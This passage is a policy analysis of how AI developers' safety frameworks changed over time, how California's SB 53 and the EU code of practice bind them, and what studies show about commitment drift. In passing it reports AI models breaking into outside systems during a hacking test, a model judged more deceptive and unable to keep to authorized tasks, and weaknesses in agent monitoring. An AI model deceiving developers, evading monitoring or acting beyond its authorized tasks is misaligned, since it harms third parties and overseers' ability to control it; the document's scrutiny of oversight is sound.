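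Some of OpenAI's strictest rules exist only in announcements. For example, OpenAI said in August that if its monitoring raises the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule is more precise than almost anything in the framework, but OpenAI could relax it without revising the framework, so outsiders might never learn of the change.

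### Telling learning from dilution

Experience sometimes justifies a weaker rule, so a change can't be judged by its direction alone. Its timing is more informative, because a company that changes a clause long before it applies to any model has less opportunity to tailor the text to a particular launch. Anthropic adopted Version 3.0 before it had declared any model over the upper thresholds, which is better than changing the rule afterwards, but it already expected to reach them and to be unable to comply. The date when a company first expects to be unable to comply is therefore more useful, though usually only insiders know it.

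It also helps to ask whether the company could have foreseen its reason when it made the promise. Anthropic's main reason in 2026 was that careless competitors might overtake a careful developer. METR had discussed this problem in its 2023 essay on these policies, and Anthropic's first version had an exception for an extreme form of it. The company learned only later that its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments were moving more slowly than it had hoped. Those discoveries support changing how the thresholds work more than they support dropping the pause, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous can also be a reason to stop.

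A replacement is as good as the old safeguard if it would have prevented the same harm. The public learns more from Anthropic's Risk Reports than it did from the old policy, but Anthropic can conclude in a report that a model is dangerous and still justify releasing it. The reports would make up for the dropped promise only if regulators, customers or the board acted on them.

Finally, a company should announce the change early enough for people to respond. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so Anthropic can comply without giving advance notice. The table applies these tests to several changes, including OpenAI's reinterpretation of its misalignment clause, which did not change the text.

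| Change | Timing | Foreseeable reason? | Replacement | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval (2024) | After missing a deadline by three days | Partly | More time for each round of tests | Yes, with the lapse |
| OpenAI drops persuasion (2025) | Before rating any model High for it | Yes | Other company policies | Yes |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders (2025) | Eight days before releasing a model under the standard | Yes | None in the text | Yes, as a "minor revision" |
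| OpenAI narrows its misalignment clause (2026) | After staff had begun using the model | Yes | None in the text | In a note to a system card |
| Anthropic drops the pause commitment (2026) | Before declaring a crossing, but expecting one | Mostly | Reports and non-binding goals | Yes, with detailed reasons |

The longer testing interval looks most like learning, even though it came after a lapse, because the delay was trivial and the reason was better testing. The changes to the insider footnote and the misalignment clause look least like learning, because both came close to a launch and neither company added anything to the text to replace what it had removed.

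OpenAI's unfinished rewrite will be a harder case, because the framework's most demanding clause has already applied to a real model. If the new version softens the instruction to halt development of a Critical model, OpenAI will have made that change after experiencing the drawbacks of a halt. It could argue convincingly for the change by showing which parts of the August pause reduced risk and which only caused delay, and by writing its new monitoring rules into the framework.

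## When law adopts the companies' own frameworks

Before 2026, an American developer that broke or weakened its safety framework mainly risked its reputation. California's SB 53 made these frameworks, which the companies had invented, compulsory and added fines. This resembles the last stage of Edelman's theory, when officials accept an organization's idea of compliance as the meaning of the law. Judges took decades to accept employers' grievance procedures in this way, while California's legislators wrote the companies' frameworks into law from the start. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states in its findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as an industry best practice.

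The legislators thought this practice was inadequate because some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. They required a framework from every developer that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

### What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves open

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. The word "approaches" is so undemanding that a developer could arguably satisfy the law on outside assessment by writing that it invites experts when it considers this useful. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards"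 and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

| Subject | What the law fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Ten topics to describe, and a duty to comply | The thresholds, the safeguards and the amount of outside testing |
| Changes to the framework | Publication within 30 days, with a justification | Whether to weaken the text |
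| Report on a new model | Publication by the day of release | When an updated model has changed enough to need a report |
| Risks of internal use | Confidential summaries to the state every three months | Another "reasonable schedule", if it prefers |
| Serious incidents | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Whether an event fits the law's definition, at least at first |

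The rule about updated models may have mattered within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that Google at first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had done more. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days before Google published a report on it. But if Deep Think was only an update, Google's own criteria determined whether it needed a report.

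SB 53 also differs from employment law in what a court can examine. An employer with an excellent grievance procedure can still lose a lawsuit, because the law bans discrimination itself. SB 53 doesn't ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, so a court would ask whether the developer followed its framework and whether it misled anyone about it, and would have little reason to ask whether the framework was adequate. Judges in employment cases gradually came to defer to employers' procedures, whereas SB 53 builds deference into the statute. Other laws, such as those on negligence and consumer protection, still apply to developers.

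Only California's Attorney General can enforce these duties, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a lapse affecting several models might lead to several fines.

The Attorney General first has to find out about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a violation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. But these protections cover only employees responsible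 for addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed a disconnected safeguard might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

An earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added this requirement, starting in 2030 to give the new profession of AI auditing time to grow. Legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. According to the committee, the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Research on employment law described a similar pattern, in which lobbying weakens a statute's wording before anyone has to interpret it. CSIS's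 *Toward a Federal Framework* compares several states' bills and finds that the strictest failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

Legislators also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. As a result, OpenAI apparently had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face intrusion, in which nobody was hurt. One category that doesn't require injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Someone could argue that the July models qualified, since their test was about hacking and not deception, but would need evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI.

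### Whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is binding

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) described the company's safety commitments as "now legally binding under California law". OpenAI now names a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as the one that law, SB 53, requires. Both descriptions may be correct if OpenAI changed which document it used to comply in the months between them.

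The Preparedness Framework has probably not been binding as a whole since 28 May, when OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF). SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, and OpenAI's new document states, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". The Attorney General could reply that the Preparedness Framework also fits the statute's broad definition, which covers any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally. But the law requires compliance with "a" framework, and if it covered every document that fits the definition, it would punish companies for publishing anything stricter than the minimum.

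SB 53 may still apply to parts of the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework cites an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail" on how OpenAI approves deployments, so the Attorney General might argue that the appendix is part of the legal document. More importantly, SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements covers anything a developer says about its "management of catastrophic risk". OpenAI may be free to ignore the Preparedness Framework, but it would risk a fine if it falsely claimed to have followed it. In February, OpenAI used the system card to disclose its narrow reading of the misalignment clause, and that disclosure probably gives it some protection against a charge of misleading the public.

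It is less clear which document served as OpenAI's legally required framework in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 had required a published framework since 1 January, and OpenAI's May announcement doesn't identify an earlier document written for that purpose. If there was none, the required framework was probably the Preparedness Framework, and the disputed clause would have been legally binding until OpenAI published a new document. SB 53 allows such a change if the developer publishes the new text and a justification.

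The choice of document affects what OpenAI has to do about dangerous models. The highest tier for cyberattacks in the Frontier Governance Framework describes nearly the same abilities as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but the legal document doesn't include the duty to halt development. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, and can continue development when the risk is acceptable. So when OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it was applying a rule from the Preparedness Framework, a document it describes as going beyond legal requirements.

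### Why a lawyer would advise vagueness

Suppose a company is choosing between two sentences for its legal framework:

1. "Outside experts will test every new model for at least four weeks before release."
2. "We may obtain input from external experts."

If the company adopts the first and releases a model after three weeks of testing, it has broken the law, and anyone who knows the dates can prove it. The second would be very hard to break. SB 53 accepts both, so a careful lawyer would recommend the second even to a company that intends to test every model for four weeks.

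The second sentence is close to OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The Frontier Governance Framework sets firm deadlines for paperwork. OpenAI will assess the framework every 12 months, decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and publish important changes within 30 days. Its promises about dangerous models depend instead on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable".

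xAI's experience shows why a company might regret using a number. In August 2025, it published a framework that barred deployment of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, the number would have given the Attorney General an unusually simple case, although xAI could still have argued about scope. A promise to "consider honesty before release" would have created no such risk.

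Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary commitments before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework to 19 December 2025 and describes the company as the first major AI company to publish such plans. Anthropic announced that the new document would serve as its framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Gallagher calls the legal document "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

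| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding under SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated AI research |
| Response to a dangerous model | A general approach to safeguards, without binding ones in Gallagher's reading | At least ASL-3 protections for the weapons thresholds |
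| Reporting | What SB 53 requires | Public Risk Reports every three to six months |

The legal document covers more risks because Anthropic dropped cyberattacks and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy. But Anthropic kept its most specific promises in the voluntary policy, as the theory predicts, and reports more under it than it has to. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports contain roughly what SB 53 requires in the regular, confidential summaries to the state.

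Anthropic had campaigned for the law partly because it would hold companies to their frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the bill "would formalize practices" the company already followed, and gave the Responsible Scaling Policy as its first example. Anthropic had put that policy outside the law's scope by the time the law took effect, and two months after that it dropped the commitment to pause.

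Anthropic could have made that change even without the separation, however. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, the company would have had to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, and it published both at once. Anthropic said in December that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". That is accurate only for commitments in the legal document, which a company can still abandon openly.

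A sincere company also has reasons to keep two documents. The legal definition of catastrophic risk may not match the dangers the company's researchers worry about most. A separate voluntary policy lets staff try a strict rule without legal trouble if the rule proves unworkable. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks. The Astra pause suggests that a voluntary document can still affect what a company does.

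Lawyers' advice is confidential, so outsiders have to infer the incentive toward vagueness from the published texts. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic fit it well, but they don't show that any engineer did less safety work because of SB 53. The incentive is also weaker than it first appears, because the fine is small. If a company would lose $50 million in sales from a four-week delay, a $1 million penalty is not a good reason to keep a precise promise or to avoid making one. Lawyers probably worry more about an official finding that the company broke the law, because investors and plaintiffs could use it.

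### The European code of practice

The European Union gives developers less freedom. The AI Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they have promised to, and following the code of practice is one way to comply. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, led the drafting of the code. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act site, the safety chapter went through several drafts, with feedback from AI developers, civil society and independent experts.

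The list of risks narrowed during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version, from July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This brought the code closer to the companies' existing frameworks, though differences remain. The requirement to assess manipulation probably explains why OpenAI covers it in its legal document after dropping persuasion from the voluntary one. The requirement has had little effect so far, because OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and lists no tiers for it.

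The code is more specific than SB 53 about what a framework has to contain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk they identify and explain how these guide their decisions. The institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) adds that safeguards and security must cover a model's entire lifecycle, which would include the internal testing that SB 53 barely addresses. Companies still propose what counts as an acceptable risk, but they have to justify it to a regulator.

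Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation. By early December, the office didn't appear to have announced a fine or a formal case against a frontier developer. Four months is too short to tell whether it is investigating quietly or accepting what companies send.

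The office's position could lead it to defer to companies. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the office is part of the Commission and not legally independent. The office helps translate the Act into codes and guidance, advises on how to comply, and enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Combining these roles gives officials technical knowledge, but they may find it awkward to reject a method they helped develop.

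Company practice also influences the rules in less formal ways. METR (2025) published a sample framework, with example language and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the European code and partly on its own catalogue of companies' frameworks. A developer could use it to write a framework that meets the law's expectations without thinking much about its own models. METR says the sample doesn't necessarily represent its idea of a good framework.

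In August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. A signature could then have replaced California's own check on whether a company kept its promises. California adopted only a much narrower provision, which allows the state to accept equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents.

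### Pressure from outside the frameworks

The first strong official response to the Hugging Face intrusion relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, not on a safety framework. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states wrote that OpenAI may have violated those laws. California, the only state that can enforce SB 53, was not among them. The letter listed 11 kinds of material that OpenAI should preserve, including records of earlier break-ins by its models and any internal complaints about testing safeguards. Such records could show how the company interpreted its promises.

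The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. OpenAI doesn't seem to have stopped them all, since by 1 September experts had tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Stopping them all would have had a serious drawback, because OpenAI relies on such tests to decide whether a model is Critical. But officials who apply general laws can ask whether the conduct itself was dangerous without first deciding whether a test run counts as a "large-scale internal deployment". The letter is only an accusation, and no court has ruled on it.

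Private lawsuits work in a similar way. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action in which the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud law and argue that the models' autonomy is no excuse. If courts accept such claims, companies could have to pay for harm their models cause, even if they worded their frameworks carefully.

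The federal government chose another voluntary promise, the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September. Its four points include internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, enough authority for the staff who oversee them, outside evaluation, and an independent board committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

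The companies thus promised, without legal force, a form of the independent auditing that California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier. If SB 53 covered a company that falsely claimed to have done the audits, the claim might still break the law as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission could also treat the claim as deceptive, as it did with Snapchat's promise of vanishing messages, though Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Neither route would help much if a company skipped the audits and said nothing about them.

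### Whether law freezes weak standards or hardens promises

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety techniques can also be a way to influence the law. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid an existing law and using it to shape a future one. A company that encrypts messages so that it has nothing to hand over to investigators is an example of the first. Yew and Judge put AI evaluations in the second category. When a company presents testing as a young science that it understands best, legislators have a reason to prefer voluntary "if-then" commitments over fixed rules.

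Companies did make this argument. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the "nascency" of evaluation science was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early, and OpenAI had used similar language the year before. But these statements don't show that the argument determined what California did. The argument was also largely true, as Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 suggests. Yew and Judge accept that a technique can both protect people and serve a company's legal interests. Their account would be most convincing if companies kept citing immature tests as a reason for delay after the tests had improved.

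The two companies' recent positions are partly at odds with this. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing of frontier models, as The Next Web described in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against, by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law.

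OpenAI had already introduced such monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion, so it was asking California to require something close to its own current practice. This is a very direct form of legal endogeneity, but it could still make the public safer, because a statute would stop OpenAI from withdrawing its new monitoring rules and would also apply to its large competitors. The weakness is that OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition describes the July intrusion well, but it would leave out a model that sabotaged OpenAI's own research without touching anyone else's systems.

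*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying the extra costs could build a "moat" around established developers. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned California that start-ups often can't absorb such costs. The objection would be serious if the new duties covered small companies, but they would mostly affect OpenAI's large rivals if California limited them to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as it did with the duty to publish a framework.

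Deckenbrunnen and colleagues make the best case for leaving some of the law open. They argue that regulators and engineers can only work out what an abstract duty means by trying to apply it, and that fixing the details too early would stop them from learning. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, similarly considers SB 53's lack of technical rules a possible strength. Edelman's research shows the risk of leaving the law open when the regulated organizations do most of the interpreting. The two views are compatible if someone outside the companies sees the evidence and can reject a bad interpretation. The AI Office has that power, while California's Attorney General mostly has to accept the standard the company wrote.

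California's law is more likely to lend credibility to weak frameworks than to lock in their content, since developers can rewrite them whenever they like. The statute directs state officials to review its definitions every year from 2027, but only those that determine which models and developers it covers. Gallagher suggests following financial accounting, where a separate nonprofit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. This would stop companies from setting the standards they are judged by, but accountants have far more experience measuring profits than anyone has measuring catastrophic risk.

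SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework first and explain the change up to 30 days later. In a smaller amendment, California could require developers to publish a weaker version at least 30 days before it takes effect. This wouldn't require the state to know the right technical standard.

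## How much drift has been measured

The disputes over OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are single cases, so they don't show how often developers let their commitments slip, which a regulator would want to know when deciding whether to tighten these laws. The largest attempt to count across many cases is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which four researchers published through Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They examined what companies did after outsiders found a problem with a model. For 86 percent of the serious problems, they found no specific public response proportionate to the risk.

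### How companies respond to outside findings

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then sorted the findings in stages.

| Stage | Findings | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Any distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse | 211 | A test result about an identifiable model or developer, pointing to a hazard that developers' own frameworks treat as credible |
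| Significant risk | 179 | A finding that met risk criteria the researchers had set beforehand |
| No adequate public response | 154 | No specific, proportionate fix that the company documented and linked to the finding |

A response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. Companies responded in this way to the other 25 serious findings.

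Suppose a university team publishes a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The finding counts as having a response if the company blocks the prompt and credits the team. If the company blocks it the same day but writes only that it has "improved safety", the finding counts as one of the 154 without a response.

A missing response therefore doesn't prove that the company did nothing. It may have fixed the problem quietly to avoid helping attackers, already been fixing it when the report came out, or disagreed with the finding. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57 percent, but the published figure would be the same. That figure can also overstate what companies did, because a company can announce a fix that doesn't work.

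It also isn't clear that companies had promised such responses. In their 2023 commitments to the White House, for example, they agreed to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, but not to publish their response to each report. A company could leave a finding unanswered and still keep that promise. And because the 86 percent figure covers three and a half years, it can't show whether companies became less responsive during that time. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

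Policymakers visibly took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. Officials had few binding powers before 2026, which may explain part of this.

The count also depends on what outsiders can test. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers ran 68 percent of them internally. Some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Such evaluators may hesitate to publish adverse findings, and the count of 1,120 can't include unpublished findings.

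### Scoring companies on their White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had signed up to between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as testing models for dangers and protecting their weights. The paper broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

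The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 judgements, and settled the rest with their colleagues. They call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous, since two people answering at random in roughly these proportions would agree about half the time. They blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording. If two people with the same evidence often disagree about whether a company has met a commitment, small changes in its conduct will be hard to measure.

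Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but that doesn't match its scores for individual companies.) Some of these companies barely develop models, and all of them have good reasons not to publish details of their security. A zero could mean that a company was careless, that it kept its security measures private, or that the commitment hardly applied to it.

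High scores are also ambiguous. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent, partly because those that make neither got the points automatically. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection organizations. The researchers used only what companies chose to publish, so Meta's permissive internal standards for chatbots talking to children could not have affected its score.

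Anthropic was the only company to score a point for a program to detect insider threats. A yes-or-no indicator can't show that an existing safeguard has become weaker, so Anthropic would probably have kept its point after May 2025, when it narrowed the range of insiders its security standard covered.

### Grading the text of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion from among the 12 frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

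A framework with a low score promises little by these standards, but the score isn't evidence that the company did less than it promised. Firm wording scored higher than phrases such as "may consider", so a company could raise its score by promising more, even if it changed nothing else. The researchers acknowledge that they may overrate companies that write detailed commitments and then don't follow through.

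SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was lenient.

Researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final version without them. A draft is not a firm commitment, but the timing makes it hard to explain the change as learning from experience. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite its commitment to share evaluation results.

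These grades can't yet show a trend across the industry. SaferAI based its first assessment, in 2024, on all of a company's public documents, but based the later one only on the company's framework. The later assessment also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's 34 percent doesn't reflect the end of its pause commitment.

According to a footnote in the study, six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had agreed to publish a safety framework but had not done so. This is the study's clearest count of unkept promises, because checking whether a document exists doesn't require interpreting a clause. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in summer 2026.

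### What the AI Safety Index says was weakened

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, ranging from benchmark results to whistleblower protections. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

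The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, says in Krishan (2026), *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that the companies have "all broken promises now". For Anthropic, "weakened" is more accurate than "broken", because it openly changed the text of its pledge before a pause was due.

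The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a C for its safety framework. The index raised this grade to a C+ that winter and to a B- in summer 2026, after the company had dropped its pause commitment. All three leading companies also scored higher overall than a year earlier.

| Company | Overall score, summer 2025 | Overall score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
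| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |

The criticism and the grades can both be right. The experts could decide for themselves how to weigh Anthropic's new reports against the lost promise, and the institute had also added two indicators and a new expert. But anyone who looked for weakening in the grades alone would conclude that the leading companies had become slightly more careful.

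The index isn't fully independent of the other evidence. Its section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so the two gradings are not separate confirmations. The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also has a stake in the subject, having launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel criticized OpenAI's reading of its misalignment clause. The experts set the grades without the institute, but the institute chose the experts and assembled their evidence.

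Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer the institute's survey. xAI had answered every earlier one. The institute says it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### Text, disclosure and conduct

Measuring drift requires evidence about a company's conduct at more than one time, but most of these studies examine the text of a commitment or what a company discloses.

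China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis could find published safety results for only 31 of the models, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. Two of them, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed the Seoul commitments, so they didn't break those commitments by not publishing results.

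| Study | What the researchers observed | A change they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of frameworks | A company stops following a clause but leaves it in place |
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own publications | A control gets weaker after the company has described it |
| SemiAnalysis, in China Economic Review | Published safety results | A company cuts back its private tests |
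| Belfer Center | Public responses to outside findings | A safeguard that no outsider has tested stops working |
| Future of Life Institute | Text, publications, survey answers and press reports | A lapse that neither the company nor a journalist reveals |

The results depend on what is assessed. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which also considers research and testing, placed Google DeepMind well ahead. Neither ranking measures how reliably the companies keep their commitments.

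Few assessments observe developers' conduct directly. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR made the first assessment from inside a frontier developer in March 2026, when it examined how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The monitoring was therefore weaker than Anthropic had realized, but one assessment can't show whether it had ever been stronger.

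Other evidence about conduct comes from people's accounts of it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that in many cases companies' "internal safeguards have not been deployed". This is a serious claim, but it doesn't come with a count. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which would be a lapse only if OpenAI had promised to finish the testing sooner.

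### Commitments that held

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

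OpenAI kept a finished product off the market because of test results, which is the best evidence so far that a safety standard can stop a launch at a leading developer. In August, by contrast, it restricted work on the original Astra but then released it with safeguards. OpenAI's safety group can't block a launch itself, so either the executives agreed with the safety staff or someone persuaded them.

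It is less clear that a published commitment led OpenAI to hold the model back. The standards Jain mentioned may not match any clause in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since few customers want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The decision came about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, when another model acting outside its authorized tasks would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release because of a safety test. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

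Anthropic also kept a commitment that cost it a Pentagon contract. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the company's models in February 2026, Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

But the limits Anthropic defended were narrow. Press reports later linked its technology to an American strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the AI Safety Index, told Krishan that the limits apply to types of use, not outcomes. A study of whether companies keep their promises would therefore count Anthropic's as kept, whatever part its system played in the strike.

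The Belfer Center's study documents 25 cases in which a company made a specific change and said that an outside finding had prompted it. These cases show that criticism can affect a model or its safeguards, but not that a commitment made the company act.

### What the public record leaves out

Broken and weakened promises are more newsworthy than kept ones. An engineer connecting a new product to the monitoring system on time rarely makes the news. When the Future of Life Institute published its 2026 index, Axios headlined its story *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. That was fair, but a headline about three companies' slightly higher scores would also have been accurate.

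Some strict decisions are more likely to become public because companies can choose to announce them. OpenAI, for example, published detailed accounts of its restrictions on Astra. A company has much less reason to disclose that it made a test easier or that nobody answered an alert.

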